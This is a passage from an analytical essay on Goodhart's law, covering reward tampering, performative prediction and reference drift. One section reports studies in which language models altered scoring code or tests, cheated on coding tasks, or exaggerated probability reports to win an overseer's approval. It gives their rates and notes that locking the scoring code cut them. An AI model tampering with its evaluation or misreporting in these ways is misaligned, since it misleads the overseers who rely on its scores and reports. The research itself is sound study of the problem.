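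The two forms need different remedies. One remedy for the first is to have the agent evaluate its future plans with its current reward function. The agent then gains nothing by changing the function, since it still evaluates the outcome with the current one. But this does not stop the agent from taping pictures to the lens, because the current function would score the pictures as real diamonds. For that problem, Everitt and colleagues suggest basing the reward on the agent's whole history of actions and observations, or on its beliefs about the world. An agent that has covered its lens with pictures has no reason to believe that the diamonds are real. Rewarding beliefs works only if the reward function can interpret them correctly.

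The remedy for function tampering can give an agent a reason to protect its current reward function, even a wrong one. This happens when the agent takes into account how a new reward function would change its later behaviour. In the first simulated world, such an agent avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks, while an agent that ignores this effect does not avoid the user and gathers diamonds as intended. Both results assume, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions.

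None of these designs ensures that the reward function is a good one. An agent with no incentive to tamper may still circle the lagoon for a badly chosen reward, and tampering may be possible even when the reward function is perfect. This independence is probably the best formal support for a separate category, but it only distinguishes tampering from badly chosen rewards, not from the four Goodhart categories.

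### Addictive drugs

Tampering can happen without anyone outwitting a measure. John and colleagues describe addiction as a proxy failure inside the brain. The brain has to compare very different options, and they argue that it uses dopamine signals as one of its proxies for value. Bursts of dopamine normally accompany unexpected rewards and help the brain learn which stimuli and actions led to them. In John and colleagues' account, the regulator is a neural circuit that sets priorities among possible behaviours, and the agents are neural representations of actions and stimuli, which compete for limited resources such as attention and time.

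Many addictive drugs act directly on the dopamine system, whether or not they benefit the person. The brain comes to overvalue the drug and whatever is associated with it. The 2019 paper on reward tampering lists such drugs as examples of function tampering, along with experiments in which rats could stimulate their own brains through an electrode and forgot to eat and sleep.

Drugs can also damage the channel for everything else it measures. Repeated use makes the brain less sensitive to dopamine, so the person needs larger doses and values other activities less. The thermostat's sensor, by contrast, is exact again once the owner removes the heating element.

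John and colleagues extend their account to unhealthy eating, but this is a doubtful case of tampering. Sweet food acts on the dopamine system through the senses, which is how the brain normally learns about food. Even if sweetness is a poor guide to nutrition, the channel still transmits it accurately.

The account also depends on what counts as a person's goal. As John and colleagues note, the economists Becker and Murphy argued that taking drugs reflects an addict's preferences by definition. If that is right, there is no gap between the proxy and the goal, and nothing has failed. But if addiction can conflict with a person's goals, it is a case of tampering without an adversary, because neural representations have no purposes of their own.

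### How often AI models alter their own scores

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how often language models exploit weaknesses in the way a task is scored. Most counted tampering together with other shortcuts or did not look for it. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks in areas such as data processing and program optimization, all of which they could complete honestly. Thaman sorted the exploits into six types, including tampering, in which a model changed the code or settings that determined its score.

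The share of runs with any exploit ranged from 0% to 13.9% depending on the model, and averaged 6.5%. Tampering made up 19% of the exploits, so models probably tampered in around 1% of runs. These models all came out by the end of 2025, so the figure may not hold for current ones.

The results for exploits of all types resemble the thermostat example, in which tampering is worthwhile because the honest route is harder. Thaman made the tasks harder to do honestly while leaving the exploits as easy as before. The exploit rate for OpenAI's o3 rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. Two Claude models that had never exploited the standard tasks exploited the harder ones in 1.8% and 1.2% of runs. Those two increases are too small to be significant on their own, but no model's rate fell.

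Training seems to matter too. Two DeepSeek models share the same base, and the one trained mainly by reinforcement learning had a rate of 13.9%, compared with 0.6% for the other. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gap.

*RewardHackingAgents* (2026) reports a much higher figure. Language models doing machine-learning engineering, with success determined by a single test score, tried to tamper with the evaluation in about half of the episodes. Locking the evaluation code eliminated the attempts but increased the median running time by 25% to 31%. The study covered only three tasks and two models, and it counted attempts rather than successful tampering.

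The difference between 1% and 50% probably reflects the tasks and counting rules as much as the models. Ulurmak and Kurban warn against pooling reward-hacking rates from different studies. They recommend that each study report, among other things, whether models could inspect the tests or scoring code, and whether the behaviour continues after someone closes the loophole.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, also tried to distinguish tampering from other cheating. They gave models programming problems that were easy to cheat on and checked separately for changes to the test files. They observed explicit reward hacking by two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, but they use the term for other kinds of cheating as well as changing the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) used coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. Leading models frequently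 passed, and stronger models generally cheated more. A pass shows that the model cheated, but not that it altered its score.

More recent studies mostly concern shortcuts that leave the scoring intact. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted exploits in text-based games and tested 12 models. On average, the models used an exploit in 17.2% of the short series of games they played. In a follow-up, five models usually did so more often when the games were harder. The exploits were finding a hidden answer, using a bug in the game, and reading or changing an opponent's instructions, none of which altered the record of who won. Changing the opponent's instructions, perhaps the closest to tampering, was the rarest, at 3.8%.

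*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, November 2026) reported that nearly every model tested on unseen coding problems tried to find the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. This is not tampering, because the test is right to mark a correct answer as correct even if the model found it. But a correct answer is then not good evidence that the model can work out the answer itself, which is a serious problem for anyone using the score to judge ability.

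These studies show that trained models sometimes alter their own scoring, and that protecting the scoring code greatly reduces this. They do not establish how often the strongest models of late 2026 would alter their scoring if they had the chance.

### Whether metric manipulation covers tampering

The 2018 classification already appears to cover this tampering under metric manipulation. As with the altered grades, it would be causal if done by a regulator and adversarial if done by an agent with other goals. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the normal cobra effect as causal Goodhart that uses metric manipulation.

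The causal structure fits. The metric depends on both the goal and something else, W. In the thermostat example, W is the sensor's extra warmth. In the simulated worlds, it is the values of a and b or the pictures on the lens, and in addiction it is the drug. The metric tracks the goal as long as W stays in its normal state, and tampering changes W.

The thermostat also seems to pass the test for a reduction. The reading tracked the room temperature, and optimization ended that. If we regard the controller as the owner's tool, the regulator has manipulated the metric. If we regard it as an agent the owner rewards for cheap readings, this is a cobra effect, and W is the cause the owner ignored. Language models trained on a score fit the second description, with the reward in place of the bounty. Garrabrant's test for causal effects gives the same result. In a building where nobody has touched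 the thermostats, someone who picks a room that reads 20 will get a warm room.

One objection is that the metric in the formal setting is a fixed function, M(s), which assigns one number to each state. If the state is the temperature of the room, M(15) was 15 before the controller acted and is 20 afterwards, so M is not fixed. On this view, the four categories describe ways in which a fixed metric can diverge from the goal, while tampering replaces the metric with another one.

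The natural reply is to include the sensor in the state. A state is then a pair (r, w), where r is the room temperature and w is how much warmer the sensor is than the room. The goal G(s) = r and the metric M(s) = r + w are both fixed functions. In every state anyone had observed, w was 0, so the metric and the goal agreed. The controller moved the system from (15, 0) to (15, 5), where M is 20 and G is still 15.

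This reply seems right. A sensor is a physical part of the house, and the 2018 paper doesn't require a state to exclude it. In the 2017 paper on corrupted rewards, for example, the observed reward is a fixed function of the state, and an agent that hijacks its reward channel has moved to a state in which the corruption function distorts the reward. The 2019 paper makes a similar point about cameras. Taping a picture to a camera's lens changes the camera's relationship to the features that matter for the task, but not its relationship to the full state of the world, because the camera still shows whatever is in front of it.

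The objection also applies the assumption of a fixed metric more broadly than Manheim and Garrabrant do. They introduce it for selection by a single regulator. In discussing causal effects, they say that an intervention changes the state space, and that the teacher who alters grades "simply changes M". Their account of metric manipulation therefore allows the metric itself to change.

Any change in a metric becomes a fixed function of a large enough state, but the reduction still has to meet the other requirements before the change counts as a Goodhart effect. If a sensor corrodes over ten years, for example, we can include the corrosion in the state just as we included the warmth, but it isn't a Goodhart effect because optimization did not cause it.

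The reply has a drawback, because enlarging the state shows that tampering is a causal effect but can't distinguish it from other causal effects. In the larger state space, heating the room and warming the sensor are both just ways of reaching a state with a higher reading. Everitt and colleagues make this point about their own definition, writing that tampering with a reward function "cannot be determined in a standard MDP", the usual mathematical model of states, actions and rewards. Whether an action counts as tampering depends on which part of the environment we interpret as the reward function, and on the conditions under which the user expected that function to work.

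Tampering is hard to separate from other proxy failures within the classification. A hotel manager who raises ratings with free drinks is tampering by the definition used here, because the guests' mood is part of the path from clean rooms to ratings. Manheim and Garrabrant, however, list this structure under intermediaries, not metric manipulation. A wind gauge that reads too low in a storm has a fault in the measurement channel, but nobody has tampered with it, and the failure is extremal. The four categories describe how a failure happens, which can't be determined from where it happens.

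Addiction fits least well. The person who takes the drug is the same organism whose brain relies on the signal, so it is reasonable to say that the regulator manipulated its own metric. This is less clear if the regulator is only one circuit in the brain, as in John and colleagues' account. Although it is hard to decide who acted, the relationship breaks in the same way as in the thermostat.

The absence of tampering from the list thus doesn't show that the list is incomplete. There is a stronger case for making tampering a distinct subcategory, because it needs different remedies. Many causal failures come from mistaken beliefs about what causes what, and better knowledge can prevent them. But the thermostat's owner might understand the heating element perfectly and still come home to a cold room. The owner has to block access to the sensor, make tampering harder than heating, or get a reading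 from somewhere the controller can't reach. Similarly, when Thaman protected the scoring process and restricted access to files, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks that models completed correctly hardly changed.

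## Measurements and predictions that change the population

Publishing a number can change the thing it describes, whereas warming a thermostat's sensor changes only the reading. Suppose 600 drivers leave a concert at once. An accident has partly blocked the main road, so driving home that way takes 30 minutes. A country road takes 15 minutes when empty, plus one minute for every 20 cars that use it. A navigation app detects that the country road is empty, predicts a 15-minute drive and recommends it. If all 600 drivers take it, the drive takes 45 minutes.

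The app's data were correct, and nobody tried to fool it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on such cases, uses a similar concert as a guiding example. *Performative feedback* is a change in a population that results from measuring it or publishing predictions about it. The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where saying a performative sentence, such as "I apologize", does something instead of describing something.

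Performative feedback looks like a candidate for a fifth category because it can occur without noise, extreme values, faulty measurement or an agent with its own goals. The main works on the subject use their own framework and do not present performative feedback as an addition to the four Goodhart categories. Any argument that it fills a gap therefore has to start from results obtained for other reasons.

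### Self-fulfilling prophecies and the Lucas critique

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible using statistics and economic theory, because a forecast with enough authority would cause economic activity that changed the outcome. Twenty years later, the sociologist Robert Merton described the *self-fulfilling prophecy*, a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. If enough depositors believe a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. The concert forecast is self-negating, since people's belief in it makes it fail.

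In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public prediction can still come true if people respond to it smoothly. Suppose that for every extra minute the app predicts for the country road, 20 more drivers avoid it. All 600 drivers take the road if the app predicts 15 minutes and none do if it predicts 45, so a prediction of p minutes leads to a drive of 60 − p minutes. The prediction matches the result at 30 minutes, when half the drivers take each road. In general, if the outcome varies continuously with the prediction, its curve must somewhere cross the line on which the two are equal.

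The Lucas critique, published by the economist Robert Lucas in 1976, applies a similar idea to policy. People's decisions depend partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy can change the relationships that economists estimated under an old one. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, cites Merton and Lucas as having dealt with the same underlying problem. But they differ in a way that matters for Goodhart's law. Lucas's policymaker relies on a relationship to pursue a goal, and the relationship breaks down. In Merton's example, a rumour that had no connection with the bank's condition becomes true, so prediction and outcome agree better than before.

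### A model of predictions that change their own data

Developers usually train a predictive model on the assumption that its predictions have no effect on the cases it will meet. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, drop this assumption. They write θ for the model's parameters and introduce a *distribution map*, D(θ), which gives the population that results when someone puts model θ to use. If ℓ(θ; z) is the model's loss, or error, on a case z, its *performative risk* is

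PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(θ; z) over cases z drawn from D(θ).

The parameters appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the population on which those predictions are tested. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the population it produced. Stability is easier to check because it requires only data that the model's user already has, while checking optimality requires knowing how the population would have responded to every other model.

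When a model's accuracy declines, the usual response is to retrain it on newer data. Each round then finds the best model for the population that the previous model produced, and a stable model is one that retraining leaves unchanged. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner state three conditions under which retraining reaches such a model:

- The loss is *strongly convex* in θ, with curvature of at least γ, so that any given data have a single best model and the loss rises steadily more steeply away from it.
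- A change in the data changes the slope of the loss by at most β times as much.
- A change in θ moves the population by at most ε times as much.

If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges to a unique stable model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. Perdomo and colleagues show that if any of the assumptions fails, retraining may never converge.

For a single predicted number with squared error as the loss, β and γ are equal, so the condition is that the outcome moves by less than the prediction does. In the concert example it moves by exactly as much, so the condition fails. If the app first predicts 15 minutes, it observes a drive of 45 and changes its prediction to 45. Everyone then avoids the country road, and the app observes a drive of 15. Its prediction keeps alternating between 15 and 45, although a prediction of 30 would have been correct.

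### A loan model that becomes accurate as defaults double

A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay. Perdomo and colleagues use this as an example of a self-fulfilling prediction. Suppose the actual default rate equals 10% plus half the predicted default rate. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) analyses feedback of the same linear form.

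Before the bank used predictions, 10% of its borrowers defaulted, so its first model predicts 10%. The default rate then rises to 15%, the bank retrains, and the next model predicts 15%. The table shows this process. The squared loss is the average squared difference between the prediction and the result, counting a default as 1 and a repayment as 0.

| Prediction | Default rate that follows | Gap in percentage points | Squared loss |
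|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 5 | 0.130 |
| 15% | 17.5% | 2.5 | 0.145 |
| 17.5% | 18.75% | 1.25 | 0.153 |
| 18.75% | 19.375% | 0.625 | 0.156 |
| 20% (limit) | 20% | 0 | 0.160 |

The gap halves each time, as the convergence result implies when ε is one half. In the limit, the prediction is exactly right and the default rate has doubled. An auditor who compared predictions with results would find nothing wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because a stable model produces data that never contradict it.

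Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe models that estimate a patient's chance of dying. If a high estimate leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, the patient may die because of the prediction, and the death will count as a correct prediction.

Although the gap shrinks, the squared loss rises, because defaults become harder to predict as the default rate climbs from 15% towards 50%. The loss is 0.1 + 0.3p for a prediction p, so the performatively optimal prediction is zero. At zero, 10% of borrowers default and the loss is 0.10. That prediction is 10 points too low, but it has a lower loss than the correct one. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that stable models can be far from optimal in this sense, and focus on minimizing performative risk directly instead of on stability.

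Optimality doesn't guarantee good outcomes either. It leads to fewer defaults here only because rare events are easy to predict, and squared loss favours near-certain default just as much. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin's bias depends partly on the model's prediction. With one choice of their constants, the stable prediction for heads is 72.2%, and heads comes up 72.2% of the time. The optimal prediction is 75%, which raises the frequency of heads to only 72.5% but makes the result slightly easier to predict. Someone who cares about defaults needs a loss that counts them. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) notes that a loss can be chosen to encourage favourable outcomes as well as accuracy, and says that accuracy in such settings may be "a paradoxical notion".

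Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways a new model can lower its performative risk. It can fit the present population better, which they call *learning*, or move the population to one where the loss is lower, which they call *steering*. When the bank raises its prediction from 10% to 15%, learning reduces the loss on its existing data from 0.130 to 0.1275. But using the new model moves the population, which raises the loss to 0.145. Each round of retraining likewise lowers the loss on existing data but raises it once the model is used.

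The bank could discover the feedback by recording its predictions and treating them as a possible cause of default. But Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that if the model always gives the same prediction to customers with the same characteristics, the bank may be unable to separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the characteristics. Adding some randomness to the predictions solves this. The bank would then find that raising the predicted risk of otherwise similar customers by 10 points raises their default rate by 5 points.

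### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

People who issue warnings usually hope to prevent what they predict. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System for middle-school pupils from 2012 to 2023. The system used more than 40 characteristics to estimate each pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time and sorted pupils into low, moderate and high risk. The department recommended that schools attend to the high-risk group first.

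Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared the predictions with graduation outcomes for about 215,000 eighth-grade pupils. Nearly 97% of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk. The system ranked pupils fairly well, giving a randomly chosen graduate a better score than a randomly chosen non-graduate about 80% of the time.

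The department assigned the labels by applying fixed thresholds to a continuous score. To test whether the labels had an effect, the study compared pupils just above and just below each threshold. These pupils were nearly alike except for the label, so a jump in graduation rates at the threshold would be an effect of the label. Among 1,888 pupils near the threshold between moderate and high risk, the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). The label "moderate" instead of "low" raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.1). Both estimates cover only districts that logged on to the system at least once a year.

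The warnings may therefore have helped, as the department intended, or they may have had no effect. Earlier trials of similar systems were not much more encouraging. In one trial of 73 schools and about 38,000 students in three Midwestern states, schools with a warning system had slightly less chronic absenteeism after a year but no improvement in suspensions or low grades.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* adds that Wisconsin did not prescribe how schools should act on the scores or systematically record what schools did. Labeling pupils high risk could also do harm. Former students told The Markup that it amounted to giving up on them or setting them apart (*Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*, 2023). The estimate of 4.8 points is a net effect, so it can't show whether discouragement offset some of the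 benefit of extra help.

The scores also understated pupils' chances of graduating. Successful warnings would produce an error in this direction, but the error seems much too large for them to explain. Among white pupils with scores of around 35%, 80% graduated, a gap many times the estimated effect of a label.

If such a system did work well, its predictions would appear less accurate. Suppose that 75% of pupils with a certain profile graduate without help and 80% with it. If a model correctly predicts 75% without help, these pupils get help, 80% of them graduate, and the prediction appears 5 points too low. Retraining would raise the prediction to 80%, which is above Wisconsin's threshold of 78.5%, so these pupils would no longer be labelled high-risk. Schools might then stop helping them, and the rate would fall back to 75%. Wisconsin trained new models every year on the five most recent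 groups of pupils whose results it knew, so a strong effect could have started this cycle over several years, but there is no evidence that it did.

The accuracy of the individual scores may also have mattered less than it seemed. Perdomo and colleagues argue that a simpler method, based only on school and district characteristics, would have directed help at least as effectively as individual scores. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts.

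### Calibrated predictions that nobody should want

A prediction is *calibrated* if events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. Perdomo's 2025 paper proves that calibrated predictions of bounded outcomes can always be found efficiently, however the population responds. The proof also covers a stricter form of calibration, which adds the requirement that predictions be right on average within many overlapping groups. Unlike the results of Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon, it doesn't require the population's response to be smooth.

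The proof relies on existing algorithms that make a series of predictions against an opponent who sees each prediction before choosing the outcome. The algorithm's errors still average out over time. A population that reacts to predictions is no harder to predict than such an opponent, so Perdomo runs the algorithm on the population for n rounds, keeps the prediction rule from each round, and picks one of these rules at random for each new case. With the best of these algorithms, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as much data.

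The concert example shows that predictions can be right on average without being useful. Suppose that every driver takes the country road if the app predicts less than 30 minutes for it, and the main road otherwise. Then no single prediction can come true, because a prediction below 30 leads to a drive of 45 minutes and any other leads to a drive of 15. But the app can predict slightly under 30 minutes on half of all evenings and exactly 30 on the others. The drive then takes 30 minutes on average, as predicted, but the prediction doesn't help any driver on any evening.

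Perdomo also proves that a perfectly calibrated predictor can explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the highest possible performative risk. Suppose people believe the predictor, and an event is exactly as likely as they believe. If the predictor always gives it a 50% chance, it happens half the time. No test can show that these predictions are wrong, but their squared loss is 0.25, the highest possible here. A prediction of 0% or 100% would also come true, with a loss of zero. If the event is the failure of Merton's bank, all three predictions are equally well calibrated, and predicting certain failure has the same squared loss as predicting certain survival.

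### Which performative cases are Goodhart effects

The causal category already covers some performative feedback, as Manheim and Garrabrant's example of a planner whose windmills slow the wind shows. The planner's goal is power, and the metric is the wind speed measured at each site. The power available rises with the cube of wind speed, so a 10% drop in speed reduces power by about 27%.

The navigation app fits the causal category too. If its operator is the regulator, the goal is a short drive and the metric is the predicted time. When few people used the app, a low predicted time meant a short drive. The operator ended that relationship by sending everyone down the road with the lowest predicted time, so the regulator's action caused the collapse.

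Performative feedback of this kind seems to fit the general definition of a causal effect but none of the three subtypes diagrammed in the 2018 paper, where the regulator intervenes on a shared cause, an intermediary or the metric. The app's advice makes the drive longer without changing the prediction of 15 minutes, and windmills reduce the power without changing the earlier measurements. In both cases, using the metric to guide decisions changes the goal directly.

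The classification changes if the regulator is a single driver. The other drivers then break the relationship, and their goals differ from that driver's only in that each wants their own trip home to be quick. This may formally count as an adversarial effect, even though no driver exploits another. Manheim's accidental steering describes it better, because each car adds a harmless amount of traffic but together they block the road.

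Kehrenberg and colleagues deny that their field is "merely a re-packaging of Goodhart's Law". They accept that the law covers bank customers who change their finances to look creditworthy, and families who buy books because a model uses the number of books at home to predict a student's success. Their counterexample is the driving route, where nobody manipulates anything. This answers Strathern's version of the law, if that version is about manipulation, but not the 2018 classification, whose windmill planner example involves no manipulator. Their conclusion is still right for a different reason, since many performative cases involve no proxy failure.

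*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) supports the reduction less directly than it appears to. It considers an agent that knows the probability p that its proposed action will succeed and reports a probability r to an overseer. A scoring rule rewards accuracy, and the overseer uses the same report to decide whether to approve the action. In the paper's running example, the agent loses (r − p)² for misreporting and gains 0.09 from approval, and the overseer wants to approve actions with at least a 40% chance of success.

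Suppose the overseer approves all reports of 0.7 or more. An agent with a true probability of 0.5 will report 0.7, because it loses 0.04 and gains 0.09 by doing so. An agent at 0.3 would lose 0.16 for the same gain, so it tells the truth. The break-even point is 0.4. The overseer approves the right actions, even though every agent between 0.4 and 0.7 exaggerates.

Lovén and Tarkoma derive a general formula for small distortions, in which the exaggeration grows with the steepness of the approval rule and shrinks with the curvature of the scoring rule. They call the shift "a quantitative instance of causal Goodhart", but the case is adversarial under the 2018 definitions, because an agent distorts the report for its own benefit. The report also has no effect on whether the action succeeds. The formula shows that an overseer can predict some Goodhart effects and allow for them, but it has little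 bearing on populations that change when nobody is gaming the measure.

Scoring a forecaster whose forecasts affect the outcome is a clearer case of a proxy diverging from its goal. A *proper scoring rule* normally gives the best expected score to a forecaster who reports the true probability. In the loan example, a forecaster minimizing expected squared loss should predict zero, even though 20% is the only prediction that comes true. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that this problem is general. If one assumes only which variables influence which, a non-constant scoring rule is proper only if the forecast does not affect its target. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) traces the same concern about question-answering AI systems back to 2017. In the four-way classification, the effect is causal if a regulator trains the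 forecaster as a tool, and adversarial if the forecaster pursues its own score.

Retraining the loan model is also a Goodhart effect if the bank's goal is a low loss in use. The proxy is the loss on data the bank has already collected. If predictions had no influence on borrowers, the two losses would differ only by sampling error. But predictions do influence borrowers, so choosing the model with the lowest loss on existing data raises the loss in use every time. The bank's action causes the discrepancy, so this effect is also causal.

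In other performative cases, a prediction changes the world but no proxy fails. An election forecast may draw voters towards the leading candidate or rouse supporters of the trailing one, the effects Simon studied. If nobody is using the forecast to pursue a goal, there is no optimization to cause a collapse. Similarly, a dropout warning may prompt a school to help a pupil. If the pupil stays, the prediction was wrong because the school achieved its goal, and the score correctly identified who needed help. This becomes a Goodhart effect only if someone then judges or retrains the system by its accuracy and withdraws the help.

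Self-fulfilling predictions are the hardest to classify because they can make a prediction agree more closely with its outcome, while the definition of a Goodhart effect requires a collapse. Whether they qualify depends on what the regulator wanted to know. Suppose a hospital wants to identify patients who would survive with full treatment. A model trained when every patient received full treatment could be a reasonable guide. Once doctors withdraw treatment from patients with poor predictions, a retrained model learns who dies under that policy and may no longer track who could have lived, which is a causal Goodhart effect. But if the hospital wanted only to predict deaths, the same records would show that the model had improved.

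The loan example depends on the goal in the same way. If the bank wants few defaults and used accuracy as its proxy, it has suffered a Goodhart effect, because its predictions became accurate while defaults rose. If it wanted only accurate predictions, it has achieved its goal at 20%. The extra defaults still harm its borrowers, but the 2018 definition excludes that harm because it is based only on the optimizer's goal.

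## Drift in what a metric refers to

A metric can stop tracking its goal even when nobody is optimizing for it. In a hypothetical country, officials want every household to be able to make telephone calls, and they measure progress by counting landlines per 100 households. At first, 90 households in 100 have a landline, and the same 90 have telephone access. A generation later, access has risen to 98 households in 100, but only 40 have a landline because most households now use mobile phones.

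In this country, the correlation between having a landline and having access fell from 1 to about 0.12 in a generation, assuming every household with a landline can make calls. This happened even though nobody was rewarded for landlines or cheated. Someone who saw only the drop could easily mistake it for an effect of Goodhart's law.

*Reference drift* is a change over time in what a metric, or the goal it stands for, refers to. In the example, the world changed while the counting rule stayed the same. A statistical office can also change the rule and keep the metric's name. If it began to count mobile phones as "lines", the figure would jump from 40 to 98 overnight, although no household had bought anything. The goal can also change. The officials may come to want internet access for everyone, which even a perfect count of telephones would not measure.

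No single source argues outright for drift as a fifth category, so the case has to be assembled from several. Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, comes closest. He says metrics fail when the measure fits the goal badly, when the system promotes cheating, and when people keep using a formerly useful measure after underlying changes have made it irrelevant. The published version, Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, keeps the third case but describes such a measure only as "lacking current validity for the goal". Neither version includes outdated measures in its later analysis of causes, though the 2018 version recommends regular reviews because metrics tend to go wrong as systems and behaviour change.

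John and colleagues offer a general reason to expect drift. A proxy can reflect only a finite set of conditions, such as those in which a species evolved or an AI system trained, but possible future conditions are unlimited, and in many of them the proxy may not correlate with the goal. They conclude that even random change in a complex environment should tend to weaken the correlation. They also mention evolutionary mismatch, as when a tendency to put on weight easily, which helped when food was uncertain, does harm when food is plentiful. The argument works only for a proxy that starts out good, since random change could as easily improve a bad one. But people mostly adopt proxies that have tracked their goals well so far, so the expectation seems reasonable.

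### Money that M1 missed

M1 measures the money that people can spend at once, mainly cash and checking deposits. In the early 1970s economists could estimate it fairly well from national income and interest rates. In *Financial Innovation and the Monetary Aggregates*, Porter, Simpson and Mauskopf (1979) compared later values of M1 with the predictions of a conventional equation fitted to American data from late 1960 to mid-1974. By early 1977 the prediction was about $34 billion too high. By early 1979 it was $414.9 billion when the actual figure was $359.2 billion, an error of 15.5%.

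Businesses had learned to get by with less cash. Moving spare money into assets that paid interest had become cheaper, and better information systems let firms predict how much cash they would need each day. Firms also made more use of repurchase agreements, which are in effect very short-term loans backed by securities. Money-market mutual funds were growing too, and typically let their holders write checks. New kinds of bank account, which legislators and regulators had recently allowed, explained at most about a quarter of the shortfall.

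Some of this closely resembles the landline case. People can use a money-market fund with check-writing much like a checking account, but M1 did not include such funds. When Porter and colleagues added repurchase agreements and money-market funds to M1, the error in early 1979 fell from $55.7 billion to $25.2 billion. They warned that this overstated the importance of the new instruments, because part of their growth came from higher yields, which the equation ignored. They put more weight on better cash management in general. A firm that needs less money has not moved it outside M1, so in that case M1 still measured money correctly, but its relationship to income had changed. In both cases, M1 had become a worse guide to spending.

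A test's answer key can go out of date in the same way. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) examined five widely used tests of language models' factual accuracy and found that a considerable portion of the items were outdated. A model that gives today's correct answer to such an item may lose a point for it.

### A new rule under the old name

According to the Federal Reserve's *Money Stock Measures* (2021), M1 rose from $4.80 trillion in April 2020 to $16.27 trillion in May. Most of the increase came from a change in definition, because the published series includes savings deposits from May 2020 onwards. Americans held $10.64 trillion of these in April, so M1 would have been $15.44 trillion that month under the new definition, and the like-for-like increase was about 5.4%. M2, a broader measure that had always included savings deposits and was unaffected by the redefinition, rose by 5.0%.

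The new rule followed the Federal Reserve's decision on April 24, 2020 to abolish a regulatory limit of six transfers a month out of savings deposits. Savings deposits then became as easy to spend as some of the checking deposits that M1 already counted. Under the old rule, M1 would have left out most of the money that now met the description. The Federal Reserve had made a similar correction before. As Duca notes in an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, the 1980 definition of M2 included money-market funds and repurchase agreements.

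Whoever maintains a metric therefore often has to choose between two kinds of drift. Keeping the rule makes the numbers comparable over time but lets their meaning change, while changing the rule preserves their meaning but makes them less comparable. A change of rule is usually easier to handle, because it has a published date and analysts can recalculate the older figures, as in the April calculation above. A change in meaning, such as landlines ceasing to represent telephone access, has no published date.

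### Criteria that change during grading

A goal can shift within an hour. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine professionals set up automatic checks on a language model's output as it picked out the entities, such as companies, named in 100 tweets. The participants marked individual outputs as good or bad, and the software chose the checks that best agreed with their marks.

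Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two participants, for example, had at first rejected any output containing an entity that was not a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift* and conclude that people cannot fully settle their criteria before judging some output.

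It is less clear that the participants' goals changed. One of them said "it's hard to know until you see it", which could mean that they had the goal all along but hadn't yet put it into words. In that case the written criterion was a poor proxy from the start. The proper-noun case looks more like a change in goals, because the participants relaxed a standard after seeing what the model produced. Either way, checks chosen to match the first few marks would have missed what the participants wanted by the end. The study was small, though, and most participants worked on a task the researchers had supplied and may have had no firm views about it.

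Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, looked for drift over a longer period by asking 63 researchers at Duke University to rate AI-generated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. They included the same human-written idea in both rounds without telling the researchers. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01). The researchers gave about the same weight to qualities such as originality and clarity in both rounds.

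The title claims more than this result supports, since a rise of that size could be chance. The evidence is clearer that individuals were inconsistent, as a person's two ratings of the same idea agreed only moderately. Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned an automatic evaluator to the first round's ratings and used it to choose ideas for the second. The apparent improvement disappeared once they corrected for the change in ratings of the repeated idea. They take this as a warning against treating one set of human ratings as a permanent standard. The warning is sensible, but the correction depends on the same uncertain 0.44-point rise, so it can't establish that standards had changed.

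### Telling a changed yardstick from a changed world

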